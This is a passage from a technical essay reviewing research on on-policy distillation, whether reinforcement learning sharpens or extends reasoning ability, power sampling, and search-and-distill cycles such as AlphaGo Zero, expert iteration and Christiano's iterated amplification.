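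The law also predicts that, with enough text and compute, ordinary training always catches up with distillation. Distillation is more efficient only when the student's budget is below a threshold that rises with the student's size, and when the teacher already exists or will have other uses. A developer who has no teacher and wants only one small model should train that model directly.

Running the teacher also takes compute. A student needs about three times as much compute to learn from a token as to read it. A teacher ten times as large needs ten times as much compute as the student to read the same token. If the student's reading takes one unit, distillation uses about 13 units per token and ordinary training uses about three. With the same compute, ordinary training could cover more than four times as much text.

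These conclusions apply only loosely to reasoning. Web text is plentiful and provides its own correct next tokens. People have written far less of the long, exploratory reasoning that R1 produces, so DeepSeek's alternative to distillation was reinforcement learning, which worked less well on its 32-billion-parameter model. The capacity gap may well occur in reasoning too, since Li, Yue and colleagues saw a similar effect, but Apple's fitted constants can't be used to choose the right teacher for a reasoning model.

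### When the teacher's grades stop helping

On-policy distillation can fail even when the teacher scores higher than the student. In the clearest demonstration, Li, Zuo and colleagues trained DeepSeek's 1.5-billion-parameter distilled model with two teachers of similar ability. One was JustRL-1.5B, a version of the same model after reinforcement learning, and the other was DeepSeek's slightly stronger 7-billion-parameter distilled model. The student closed more than 80% of the gap to JustRL when JustRL was the teacher, but didn't improve at all when the 7-billion model was.

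The researchers then made JustRL the student. When the teacher was JustRL's own version from before reinforcement learning, JustRL lost almost exactly what it had gained from that training. When the teacher was the 7-billion-parameter model, JustRL fell to about the same level, even though this teacher scored higher than JustRL.

The two DeepSeek students had been trained on the same 800,000 examples. They evidently gave high probability to much the same tokens, so the smaller one could gain little from the larger. JustRL had gained something new through reinforcement learning. Consistent with this, the 1.5-billion-parameter student did improve when it learned from Skywork-OR1-Math-7B, another 7-billion-parameter model, which its developers had made by applying reinforcement learning to DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter student.

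A teacher whose reasoning is too different causes the opposite problem. In *Scaling Reasoning Efficiently via Relaxed On-Policy Distillation*, Ko, Abdali and colleagues (2026) tried two teachers with the same 1.5-billion-parameter student and averaged the student's accuracy over six mathematics tests.

| Training | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 44.4% |
| Reinforcement learning (GRPO) | 47.8% |
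| Fine-tuning on answers from Skywork (72.5%) | 51.5% |
| On-policy distillation from Skywork | 54.4% |
| Same, with capped penalties and selected tokens | 57.1% |
| On-policy distillation from Phi-4-Mini-Reasoning (64.5%) | 35.1% |
| Same, with capped penalties and selected tokens | 47.0% |

Phi-4-Mini-Reasoning comes from a different model family. It scored 20 points higher than the student, yet learning from it lowered the student's score by nine points. The reason may be that when the teacher gives a token almost no probability, the ln T(yₜ) term in the reward becomes a huge negative number, whether the token is an error or just unfamiliar phrasing. Ko and colleagues estimate that the most negative 1% of tokens accounted for more than 95% of the magnitude of the early updates. Their method limits how negative a reward can be. It also ignores the most negative tokens early in training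 and later concentrates on tokens where the student is uncertain. Even with the good teacher, the student closed only 45% of the gap.

Li, Zuo and colleagues found a simpler way to remedy a mismatch by fine-tuning the student on the teacher's written answers before on-policy distillation. After fine-tuning on 200,000 of these answers, distillation worked better from the start and ended at a higher level. Thinking Machines Lab's recipe also began with fine-tuning, which may be one reason it succeeded.

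Long answers also cause trouble, because the teacher has to grade text it would not have written. Li, Zuo and colleagues cut off the student's long answers at various points and let the teacher finish them. The teacher's accuracy was 37 points higher than the student's when it took over after 1,000 tokens, but only two points higher after 16,000. Training worked best with answers of 3,000 to 7,000 tokens. With limits of 10,000 or more it became unstable, and the instability began at the end of the answers. This is a serious limitation for agents, whose tasks can run much longer.

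Even successful distillation runs tend to level off. In *Distilled Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) found that on-policy distillation improved quickly and then stalled or declined, while reinforcement learning improved more slowly but for longer. Adding the two methods' losses together did not prevent the decline. The paper's proposed method uses the reward for correctness to determine whether to reinforce an answer, and uses the teacher only to determine which of its tokens deserve the most credit. With this method, Qwen3-4B's average on mathematics tests rose from 46.3% to 59.0%, three points more than with on-policy distillation.

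Researchers disagree about how much of the benefit comes from the teacher. *Does On-Policy Distillation Really Distill?* reports that replacing the teacher's grades with a fixed penalty worked just as well, apparently because both discourage the student from writing improbable tokens. This resembles the earlier finding that a model can improve by training on its own unchecked programs when the sampling excludes unlikely tokens. A teacher-free method based on this idea raised Qwen3-1.7B's score on AIME 2024 by 35 points, from about 13% to 49%. But Feng and colleagues measured 48.3% for Qwen3-1.7B before any extra training, so the method may mostly have brought out reasoning that the released model already shows under other settings. A fixed penalty also can't explain why two teachers of similar strength had such different effects on DeepSeek's 1.5-billion-parameter student.

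### Weaker teachers with more attempts

If a filter removes wrong answers, a weak teacher can make up for a lower success rate by trying more often. *Smaller, Weaker, Yet Better* (Bansal et al., 2024) tested this with the 9-billion- and 27-billion-parameter versions of Google's Gemma 2. The smaller model can generate three solutions with the compute the larger one needs for one. At equal compute, its solutions covered more problems and were more varied, but more of them reached the right answer through faulty reasoning. Models fine-tuned on the smaller model's solutions still did better than those fine-tuned on the larger model's, even when the student was the 27-billion-parameter model.

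The coverage formula shows when this works. If the large model solves a problem 30% of the time and the small one 20% of the time, three attempts by the small model succeed at least once 49% of the time. If the small model's rate is only 5%, three attempts give 14%, and the large model is the better source. The Gemma 2 models are old and fairly close in ability, so the result is little help in choosing between a current small model and a far stronger one on hard problems.

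### Passing on what a small model learned

Feng and colleagues take a weak teacher further with a method called Direct On-Policy Distillation. Reinforcement learning is cheaper on a small model, so they run it there and then transfer the change it caused to a larger one. For each token, they compare the small model's probabilities before and after its training:

r(token) = ln T_after(token) − ln T_before(token)

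The reward is positive for tokens that reinforcement learning made more likely and negative for those it made less likely. The larger student generates its own answers and trains on these rewards, with a penalty for drifting from its starting point. With a penalty strength of 1, the student's ideal final probabilities are its original probabilities multiplied by T_after/T_before and rescaled to add up to 100%.

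Suppose reinforcement learning raised the small model's probability of taking a good step from 10% to 30%, and the larger student already takes it 60% of the time. Training the student to imitate the small model would pull it down towards 30%. Applying the small model's change to the student instead multiplies the probability of the good step by 3 and that of the alternatives by 0.78, which raises the student from 60% to 85% after renormalizing.

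In the main experiment, the small models were DeepSeek's 1.5-billion-parameter student before reinforcement learning and JustRL-1.5B after it.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Small model, before → after reinforcement learning | 28.5 → 51.3 | 24.0 → 37.5 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, before → after transfer | 48.3 → 58.3 | 36.8 → 43.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | 72.5 → 77.6 | 65.6 → 68.8 |
| DeepSeek's 7B student | 56.7 → 63.1 | 40.5 → 48.8 |

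The last two students improved even though they were already better than JustRL. Ordinary on-policy distillation from JustRL lowered the 7-billion-parameter student's AIME 2024 score from 56.7% to about 50%. The students gained less from the transfer than the small model itself had gained, and the student that gained the most on AIME 2024 was nearly the same size as the teacher.

Feng and colleagues emphasise that the transfer to Qwen3-1.7B took only about four hours on eight A100 graphics processors. That figure excludes the small model's reinforcement learning, which took about 160 hours on 32 processors when they ran it themselves in a separate comparison. Training the 7-billion-parameter model directly took about 320 hours, so the whole indirect route takes about half as long. It also gave better accuracy for the same number of reinforcement learning steps. The saving grows if a developer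 reuses one small model's training run for several larger models, since each additional transfer takes only a few hours.

The method becomes unreliable when the student writes text unlike anything the small models would write, because the ratio between their probabilities can then be large and meaningless. Qwen3-1.7B averaged 48.8% on the two tests after 40 steps when training answers were limited to 2,000 tokens, and 45.6% when the limit was 6,000. The best strength for the drift penalty also varied between pairs of models, so Feng and colleagues adjust it automatically during training. *Learning beyond Teacher* (2026) similarly found that comparing a teacher with its version from before reinforcement learning improved distillation into a smaller student. This requires access to both versions, which developers of closed models rarely provide.

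## Does training add ability or make existing ability reliable?

Reinforcement learning greatly improved DeepSeek's smallest student model on AIME 2024, and Feng and colleagues transferred part of that gain to larger models. Neither result shows whether the small model learned to solve problems it couldn't solve before or became more reliable on problems it could already solve sometimes.

### Sharpening and discovery

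*Sharpening* makes answers that a model could already produce more likely. *Discovery* means that the trained model solves a problem that the original model could not solve within the same budget. The budget is essential, because an ordinary language model gives every text some probability above zero. We can therefore describe any trained model as the original one with a factor w(y) applied to each answer:

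π_trained(y) = w(y) · π(y)

Without a budget, all training would count as sharpening, even training that turned a random typist into a mathematician.

Let p₀ be the original model's chance of solving a problem with one sample of limited length, and p₁ the trained model's chance. A model averages at least one success in k samples if its chance per sample is at least 1/k. Training sharpens an existing ability if p₁ > p₀ ≥ 1/k, and it produces a discovery if p₀ < 1/k ≤ p₁. The same improvement can count as either, depending on k.

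| Success rate before → after | k = 16 | k = 128 | k = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% → 60% | sharpening | sharpening | sharpening |
| 1% → 20% | discovery | sharpening | sharpening |
| 0.05% → 20% | discovery | discovery | sharpening |

Researchers can only estimate p₀. They usually draw k samples and call a problem unsolved if all of them fail, but all k will fail about 37% of the time when p₀ is 1/k.

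### The case for sharpening

The argument that training only sharpens a model, making it more likely to solve problems it could already solve, has two premises. The first is that the original model, given enough samples, solves nearly every problem the trained model solves. The second is that any problem a model solves under repeated sampling was already within its ability.

The best-known evidence for the first premise comes from Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. For mathematics, they mainly used Qwen2.5 base models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and Llama-3.1-8B. They compared each model with a version that other researchers had trained by reinforcement learning on GSM8K and MATH, rewarding only correct answers. Both versions received the same prompt without worked examples and could write up to 16,384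 tokens per answer. They also ran similar comparisons on programming problems and questions about images.

With one sample, the trained models did better. As the number of samples, k, rose into the tens or hundreds, the base models overtook them on all the benchmarks. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about nine points ahead at k = 128. Two other trained models, chosen for their strong AIME results, began with leads of up to almost 30 points but also lost them as k rose. In one training run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell.

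Training can raise pass@1 while lowering coverage with many samples. Suppose each sample from a base model has a 30% chance of solving any problem in one half of a test set and a 2% chance in the other half. Training raises the first rate to 80% and lowers the second to 0.1%. Pass@1 rises from 16% to 40%, but coverage with 128 samples falls from 96% to 56%.

Reinforcement learning does little to preserve correct answers that the model rarely produces. Under GRPO, the model learns nothing from a problem when every answer in a group fails. With eight answers per group and a 1% success rate, that happens 92% of the time. Meanwhile, training on other problems keeps changing the model's behavior.

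Yue and colleagues also tested six reinforcement learning algorithms, measuring how far each trained model's pass@1 fell short of the base model's pass@256. The gap was large in every case and varied little between algorithms, so training had made the models reliable on only some of the problems the base model could solve with repeated sampling. In contrast, models distilled from a stronger teacher often solved problems that their base models did not solve even with many samples. The researchers attribute this to new reasoning patterns from the teacher.

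In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) found 29 GSM8K problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B failed with greedy decoding but solved after reinforcement learning. They then sampled the original model 64 times on each problem. It solved 23.5% of them with one sample, 78% with eight and all 29 within 64. This supports the first premise, but the test is easy because the original model already solved these school problems almost a quarter of the time on average. They counted as unsolved only because greedy decoding gives a model a single attempt.

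### Similar gains without training

If training only sharpens the original model's distribution, sampling that model in a better way should produce similar gains. *Reasoning with Sampling* tests this with the *power distribution*, which makes the probability of each complete answer y proportional to π(y)^α, where π(y) is its probability under the original model. With α = 4, an answer that was twice as likely as another becomes sixteen times as likely.

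Lowering the temperature has a related effect, but it works on one token at a time. Suppose a model starts with token A 40% of the time and then always finishes the same way. Otherwise it starts with B and chooses evenly between two endings, so each of those answers has a probability of 30%. The power distribution with α = 4 raises the probability of the A answer to 61%, because it is the most likely complete answer. A temperature of 1/4 lowers it to about 16%, because B is the more likely first token.

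Computing the power distribution exactly would require adding up the probabilities of all possible answers. The sampler in *Reasoning with Sampling* approximates it by repeated rewriting. It writes a block of 192 tokens, picks a random position in the text so far and rewrites everything after that position. It keeps the rewrite y′ in place of the existing text y with probability

min(1, [π(y′)^α · q(y)] / [π(y)^α · q(y′)])

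where q is the chance that the rewriting step would produce the text in question. After ten rewrites, the sampler adds the next block. It never checks whether an answer is correct.

The table compares single answers from Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The reinforcement learning was GRPO on MATH problems.

| Method | MATH500 | HumanEval | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 49.6% | 32.9% | 27.8% |
| Low temperature | 69.0% | 51.2% | 35.3% |
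| Power sampling | 74.8% | 57.3% | 38.9% |
| Reinforcement learning | 78.5% | 53.7% | 39.9% |

On MATH500, power sampling achieved 87% of the gain from reinforcement learning. With many samples, its coverage remained as high as the original model's, while the trained model's levelled off. However, lowering the temperature alone achieved 67% of that gain, so most of the improvement required neither training nor the new sampler. The trained models were also sometimes a weak baseline. Reinforcement learning on mathematics lowered Phi-3.5-mini's HumanEval score from 21.3% to 13.4%.

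Some gains come mostly from learning to format answers correctly. Du and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct a short period of reinforcement learning, which raised its accuracy from 5.0% to 17.5% when answers had to appear in a set format. The improvement was much smaller under a grader that ignored format. The researchers identified patterns of internal activity that training had strengthened, mostly connected with arithmetic symbols, paragraph breaks and answer markers. Strengthening these patterns in the original model, without the training, raised its score to 19.2%. Longer training improved more than formatting, as a further 2,000 steps raised accuracy from 30.0% to 40.8% under the grader that ignored format.

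### How a model can improve on its own judgement

*Self-Improvement in Language Models* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2024) offers a formal explanation of how a model can improve without outside information. A model can compute the probability of a finished answer with little compute, but finding its most probable answer can require an enormous search. The model may therefore contain useful information that ordinary sampling rarely brings out. Training can do the search in advance and make the resulting answers easy to generate.

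In their theory, a *self-reward* r(y) scores an answer using only the original model. Sharpening moves the model towards the answer with the highest self-reward. This definition of sharpening is narrower than the usual one because it excludes rewards from an outside checker. Their main example is r(y) = ln π(y), which gives the highest self-reward to the answer that is most probable under the original model.

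They analyse two ways to train towards it. One is to fine-tune on best-of-n winners, with the self-reward as the scorer. The other is reinforcement learning with a penalty of strength β for drifting from the original model. The ideal result of the second method is proportional to

π(y) · e^(r(y)/β) = π(y)^(1 + 1/β)

This is the power distribution with α = 1 + 1/β. A penalty of β = 1/3 gives α = 4, the value used in *Reasoning with Sampling*. As β approaches zero, the distribution concentrates on the most probable answer.

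Huang and colleagues prove that training can reach answers with a high self-reward, but their theory assumes that those answers are also good. They provide some evidence for this assumption. For example, Phi-3.5-mini gave noticeably higher probabilities to its correct MATH answers than to its wrong ones. The fine-tuning method also works only if the original model gives the best answers enough probability. If an answer appears once in 10,000 samples, a batch of 50 contains it only 0.5% of the time. Huang and colleagues prove that reinforcement learning can avoid this requirement by deliberately exploring unusual answers.

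Sharpening makes a model worse when its confidence is misplaced. Suppose a model gives 40% of its probability to one wrong answer and 30% to the right one, and spreads the rest over many others. With α = 4, the right answer falls to about 24% and the wrong one rises to about 76%. Training with a checker that could identify the right answer would instead raise that answer's probability. Because the checker adds information, the theory alone can't explain why reinforcement learning with a checker stays close to what the base model could do. That limit is an experimental finding about current methods.

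### Borrowing tokens from the trained model

On harder problems, the original model's confidence is a less useful guide. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested power sampling on Qwen3-4B-Base and on a version they had trained with GRPO. On MATH-500, power sampling raised the base model's accuracy from 71.1% to 73.5%, while reinforcement learning reached 84.4%. Their ordinary samples already used a temperature of 0.6, which may partly explain why the gain was smaller than in the earlier experiment. On AIME 2024, power sampling scored 9.6%, compared with 10.0% for ordinary sampling, 16.7% for greedy decoding and 23.1% for the trained model. On AIME 2025, it did no better than greedy decoding. It also left more AIME answers unfinished at the 8,192-token limit.

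They then generated answers with the original model, but replaced some of its tokens with the trained model's. At each position, they compared the two models' most probable next tokens. If these differed, they used the trained model's token. Otherwise, they sampled from the original model. The table gives results on 120 AIME problems.

| Method | One sample | At least one of 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 10.0% | 30.0% |
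| Original model, starting with "Alright" | 13.2% | 35.0% |
| Original model with borrowed tokens | 18.4% | 43.3% |
| Trained model | 19.3% | 40.0% |

Taking about 4% of tokens from the trained model recovered 90.5% of its gain in single-sample accuracy. Starting with "Alright", the trained model's usual first word, recovered 35%, although the word has no mathematical content. The later choices mattered more. When the researchers kept the same opening but used the original model's preferred token wherever the two models disagreed, accuracy reached only 14.7%. Simple rules for inserting words such as "Wait" didn't reproduce the benefit either.

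These results make it unlikely that the trained model learned a large body of new mathematics, since the original model could write 96% of the text. But 4% of an average answer is about 250 tokens, and each one affects what the original model writes next. The trained model was better at choosing how to continue at those points. The experiment doesn't show how often the original model would make enough of the same choices by chance.

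Mixing the models also reduced the loss of coverage. With 256 samples per problem, the combination solved 67.5% of the problems, compared with 61.4% for the trained model alone. However, the combination used more compute per sample because it required running both models at every token.

### Finishing, reliability and new solutions

A model can also improve by reaching an answer before it runs out of tokens. Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, separated this effect from better reasoning in twenty released models with between 1.5 and 32 billion parameters. All twenty had started from models that could already reason at length, mostly thanks to distillation. Yang drew eight answers per problem from each model and its starting point, using the same token limits, and divided the change in accuracy into three parts:

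- *Finishing* is the gain from completing more answers within the limit.
- *Reliability* is the gain from being right more often once an answer is complete.
- *Reach* is the gain on problems where the starting model completed all eight answers and got every one wrong, minus the corresponding loss on problems that only the starting model solved.

Suppose the starting model completes 60% of its answers and half of those are right, so its accuracy is 30%. After training, it completes 90% and 55% of those are right, so its accuracy is 49.5%. If reach is zero, Yang's formulas assign 0.30 × 0.55 = 16.5 points of the gain to finishing and 0.60 × 0.05 = 3 points to reliability.

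With limits of 4,000 and 8,000 tokens, finishing within the limit accounted for 82% of the change. On problems where the trained models had an advantage at 4,000 tokens, they scored 68% and the starting models scored 44%. The starting models scored 80% on these problems when given 64,000 tokens. Much of the apparent improvement in reasoning at 4,000 tokens therefore came from using fewer tokens.

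The main source of the gain depended on whether the starting model had enough tokens to finish its answers. For sixteen of the twenty models, the token limit used in training let the starting model finish at least 93% of its physics answers. These models gained an average of 3.2 points on physics from reliability and 0.2 from finishing. The other four gained an average of 7.8 points from finishing and 0.2 from reliability. Across all twenty, reach averaged only 0.3 points, and it was never more than 2.1 points on any of the four sets of physics and mathematics problems.

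Yang also checked 144 cases in which only the trained model had solved a physics problem. For 121 of them, Yang drew 56 more samples from the starting model, which solved 87. Many of the remaining cases disappeared when Yang sampled both models again, and others involved only the form of the answer. Only five of the 144 looked like real advances in physics. Eight samples are too few to identify a discovery reliably, since a model with a 10% chance of success fails all eight 43% of the time. At a limit of 16,000 tokens, the starting models had 153 apparent discoveries over the trained models, while the trained models had 128 over the starting models.

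The definition of reach also excludes some possible discoveries. If the starting model never solved a problem but left even one of its eight answers unfinished, Yang counted any gain on that problem under finishing or reliability. Such problems made up about a tenth of the total gain where the starting model had enough room and a third where it did not. Even with 64,000 tokens, the starting models solved fewer than half of the ones that the trained models got right. Counting them as new solutions would raise ProRL v2's reach to 6.7 points but leave the other models near or below two. ProRL v2 had trained for 3,000 steps and also accounted for two of the five real advances, so very long training may do more than these averages indicate.

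### When a rare success counts as ability

The second premise of the sharpening argument is that one correct answer among many samples proves ability. On tests with short answers, that correct answer may be a guess. At k = 128, random guessing would solve 12% of AIME problems. Guessing can favor a base model, because its samples vary more and so cover more of the possible answers.

Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to problems that a model solved less than 5% of the time. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one sound solution to 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model to 23 of 25. On AIME 2024, the figures were five of six for the base model, leaving out one unclear case, and four of six for the trained model. These samples are small, but I see no sign in them that guessing favoured the base model. Guessing is also unlikely to explain the programming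 results, since a model can hardly guess a program that passes every test.

The choice of k is harder to settle. Yue and colleagues accept that an astronomically large k would make the comparison meaningless, but argue that 128 or 1,024 samples are a realistic budget. That budget is reasonable for a developer who can check answers automatically, but a user who sees one answer and cannot check it gets almost nothing from a success rate of one in a thousand. The same uncertainty applies to CANON's newly solved problems, because the original model might have solved them with many more samples.

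Small changes in reliability can have large effects on long tasks. If a task has m steps and the model gets each one right with probability s, independently of the others, it completes the whole task with probability sᵐ. If training raises s from 80% to 95%, the chance of completing a ten-step task rises from about 11% to about 60%.

| Steps in the task | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 95% |
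| 10 | 11% | 60% |
| 40 | 0.013% | 13% |

With 128 samples per task, the same training counts as sharpening on the ten-step task and discovery on the forty-step task. Before training, the model could already perform every step of the forty-step task, so in one sense it had the ability. But it would have needed about 7,500 attempts on average to complete the task, so using the model this way would have required a very large sampling budget and a checker. After training, it succeeds about one time in eight.

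In practice, the steps in a solution are rarely independent. A model that misunderstands a problem may get every step wrong, and one that checks its work may recover from a mistake. The table still shows why an experiment on short problems can underestimate what training adds on longer ones.

### Training on single steps

In *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) directly tested whether small gains multiply. They created calculation tasks in four artificial systems that the models were unlikely to have seen. In one, the model adds movements along a line, with distances written in base 7 using letters for digits. Another is based on a Rubik's Cube. They trained Qwen, Llama and Gemma models by reinforcement learning on 12,800 single-operation problems, then tested them on 800 problems with two to five operations.

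The original models failed some of the test problems in all 128 samples. After training, the models solved 22.6% of these at least one time in eight, and their success rate on the solved problems averaged about 60%. The success rate on a whole problem correlated with the product of the success rates on its steps (0.69 to 0.96). Since the models had not trained on any multi-step problems, the gains must have come from skills they learned on single steps.

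Wang and colleagues regard these as new abilities because they define an ability by whether a model can solve a problem within a fixed number of samples. In their example, training raises the success rate on each of five steps from 30% to 70%, and on the full problem from 0.24% to 17%. At a success rate of 0.24%, the chance of getting at least one correct answer is 27% with 128 samples and 91% with 1,000. Some of the problems considered impossible may therefore have been solvable with more samples. The average reward also began near zero in training, even though each problem had only one step, so part of the early improvement may have come from learning the notation or the answer format.

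The result is compatible with the narrowing that Yue and colleagues found. Wang and colleagues trained their models on single steps, which gave them frequent rewards to learn from, and then tested them on longer problems that combined those steps. The models in the earlier experiments trained on whole problems and could learn little from the ones they almost never solved. Training on single steps also made the Llama and Gemma models noticeably worse at some operations they had already mastered, while the Qwen models declined much less.

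### A curriculum with help from a teacher

Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tried to widen coverage by concentrating on problems near the limit of what a model could solve. They applied the method to five Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek models in three rounds. In each round, they:

1. drew 256 samples per training problem and sorted the problems by how many attempts the model needed;
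2. fine-tuned the model on solutions written by a teacher for 20 to 43 problems that it solved rarely or not at all;
3. ran reinforcement learning on problems from a suitable range of difficulty.

A few successes are enough to make a problem useful for reinforcement learning. If a model's success rate is p, a group of G answers contains both right and wrong ones with probability

1 − (1 − p)ᴳ − pᴳ

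Raising the model's success rate per attempt from 0.1% to 5% increases the chance of at least one success in a group of eight attempts from under 1% to 34%. The teacher's solutions therefore only have to make the model succeed occasionally, and reinforcement learning can then make it succeed reliably.

Across AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and MATH500, the curriculum raised average coverage with 256 samples by 9.8 points, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5. The reported counts for the five models include 538 cases in which the original model failed a problem in all 256 attempts. After the curriculum, the models solved 226 of these. The counts also imply 38 cases in which a model no longer solved a problem it had solved before, so the net gain was 188. The exact size of this shift is uncertain, because the counts don't always match the reported coverage. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct,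 the coverage figures imply 53 unsolved problems, but the count is 86.

The gains were also uneven. On Qwen3-8B, ordinary reinforcement learning reached higher coverage than the curriculum on two of the three tests. The low starting scores make the gains harder to interpret. The original Qwen3-8B solved 0% of AIME 2024 with one sample and only 23.3% with 256, whereas Kaur and colleagues measured an average of 63.5% with one sample for the same model on three competitions. A tight token limit could explain this difference. If so, some of the newly solved problems may be ones the original model didn't have enough tokens to finish.

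Even if the wider coverage is real, it doesn't show that reinforcement learning alone produces discoveries. The teacher supplied solutions to problems that the model couldn't solve, which fits the finding by Yue and colleagues that distillation can widen coverage. The curriculum used only 60 to 103 of these solutions per model over the three rounds, far fewer than ordinary distillation uses, so reinforcement learning may have spread their effect to other problems. Cai and colleagues compared the curriculum only with the original models and with ordinary reinforcement learning. Fine-tuning on the teacher's solutions without reinforcement learning, and running the same curriculum without a teacher, would help to separate the causes.

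## Repeating the cycle of search and distillation

The curriculum in the last experiment ran for three rounds. Many training methods repeat search and distillation in this way, with each search using the model trained in the previous round.

### Why a second round can add to the first

Suppose a model solves new problems 20% of the time. Each round, the developer draws four samples per problem, uses a perfect checker to pick a correct one, and trains a student that keeps half the gain.

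| Round | Before | With four samples | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 59% | 40% |
| 2 | 40% | 87% | 63% |
| 3 | 63% | 98% | 81% |
| 4 | 81% | 99.9% | 90% |

A single round could not achieve this with any number of samples. Even if the search solved every problem, the student would reach only 60%, because it keeps half of the 80-point gain. Later rounds add less because the search has less room to improve on the model. The example also assumes every problem has the same chance of success. A problem the model never solves would remain unsolved in every round unless training on other problems helped.

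### AlphaGo Zero

The best-known example of the cycle is AlphaGo Zero, a program from DeepMind that learned to play Go without any human games. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe a neural network that reads the board and produces a probability for each possible move and a value v, its estimate of who will win. The network starts with random weights. Training then repeats these steps:

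1. The program plays against itself. Before each move it runs 1,600 simulations of *Monte Carlo tree search*, which explores possible continuations of the game. At each point in a simulation, it follows the move with the highest Q + U. Q is the average value of the positions that earlier simulations reached through that move. U is a bonus proportional to P/(1 + N), where P is the network's probability for the move and N is the number of times the search has tried it.
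2. When a simulation reaches a new position, the network evaluates it, and the program updates Q for every move that led there.
3. The program converts the number of visits to each move into search probabilities π and draws its actual move from them.
4. When the game ends, the rules of Go determine the result z, which is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss.
5. Training adjusts the network to reduce (z − v)² − Σ π ln p, plus a small penalty on large weights. This brings its value estimates closer to the game results and its move probabilities p closer to those of the search. The updated network guides the next games.

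Suppose the network gives three moves probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, but the search visits them 400, 1,120 and 80 times. If the search probabilities are proportional to the visits, the training target is 25%, 70% and 5%, and the KL divergence from the search to the network is 0.34 nats. A network that learned this target would direct the next search to the second move from the start, leaving more simulations for examining the opponent's replies.

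After three days of training and 4.9 million games, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. Silver and colleagues then trained a larger network for 40 days and compared it with earlier programs on an Elo scale, where a 200-point lead means winning about 75% of games.

| Player | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero with search | 5,185 |
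| AlphaGo Master, which also used human games | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Lee, which beat Lee Sedol in 2016 | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Fan, which beat the European champion in 2015 | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Zero's network without search | 3,055 |

Without search, the network was nearly as strong as AlphaGo Fan, which searched using 176 graphics processors. But search still added 2,130 Elo points. By the usual Elo formula, the network alone would beat the full program about once in 200,000 games. Part of this gap may come from the search time in the comparison, which was five seconds per move, compared with about 0.4 seconds in the three-day training run.

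### Expert iteration

Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017) independently developed the same method in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* and named it *expert iteration*. The search is the "expert" and the network is the "apprentice" that learns from it. They point out that how fast the apprentice improves depends on how much better the expert is, which limits the apprentice's gain in one round, and on how closely the apprentice comes to match the expert.

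Their experiments used Hex, a board game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides. They first trained a network to imitate an ordinary tree search with 10,000 simulations per move. The network alone won 87 of 162 games against that search. A new search guided by the network won 97% of its games against the old one. Consulting the network halved the speed of the search, but using the same extra time to double the simulations in the ordinary search gave it only a 56% win rate.

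After further rounds, the networks alone comfortably beat the searches from earlier rounds. The final program won 75.3% of its games against MoHex 1.0, a tournament-winning Hex program, when both used 10,000 simulations, and 59.3% when MoHex used 100,000. Its training curves had not levelled off.

### Christiano's scheme

In *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification*, Paul Christiano (2017) proposed using the same cycle to make a model more capable while keeping it aligned, meaning roughly that it tries to do what people want. His scheme, *iterated distillation and amplification*, starts with a model that is already aligned.

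In the amplification step, a person breaks a hard question into parts, gives each part to a copy of a model that can answer simpler questions, and combines the answers. Distillation then trains a new model to give the combined answer directly, and copies of that model help the person with still harder questions. If both steps preserve alignment, repeating them could produce a very capable model without anyone having to write a reward function that captures everything people care about. Christiano thought that searching for ways to achieve a simple goal in the real world would not preserve alignment, but that letting a well-intentioned model think for longer might.

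According to OpenAI, expert iteration reinforces an existing training signal, such as the result of a game, while iterated amplification builds up a signal for tasks that begin without one. Iterated amplification therefore applies to more tasks, but its mistakes are harder to correct. Readers of Christiano's post objected that a game of Go ends with a winner, which corrects mistaken predictions, and that nobody had shown how to make the distillation step safe. The language-model experiments described below mostly measure accuracy, so they provide little evidence on whether the process would preserve alignment.

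### Reasoning models as a source of training data

In January 2025, the independent writer Gwern Branwen applied the lesson of AlphaGo Zero to reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1, which explore a problem at length before answering. He argued that such models are most valuable for producing training data for their successors. Whenever o1 solves a problem, the developer can remove the dead ends from its reasoning and train the next model on the cleaned-up solution. The new model makes better guesses from the start, so its search can solve harder problems.

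Gwern expected extra search with a fixed model to stop helping quickly, after which the developer would need a better model to guide the search. A result in *DeepSeek-R1* fits this view. GPT-4o solved 24.7% of competition problems from 2024 when it gave one answer to each, and voting over 16 answers barely improved its score, even though this used more tokens in total than R1 did.

Gwern also expected developers to use most of their compute on generating answers and little on fine-tuning. AlphaGo Zero already had this split. If its 4.9 million games averaged 200 moves, the search evaluated about 1.6 trillion positions, while training processed about 1.4 billion. Even if training on a position takes three times as much compute as evaluating it, the search used more than 99% of the total.

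Gwern's remarks about unreleased models were conjecture. For example, he wrote that Anthropic had kept a large Claude model private and distilled it into a smaller one, and he inferred from the speed and price of Google's Flash models that they had a larger teacher. Leading developers do now have stronger models than those they release, but that doesn't show how they use the unreleased ones. He was mildly surprised that OpenAI had released o1-pro instead of reserving its compute for training. Others in the discussion pointed out that releasing a model brings in user feedback and attracts investors.

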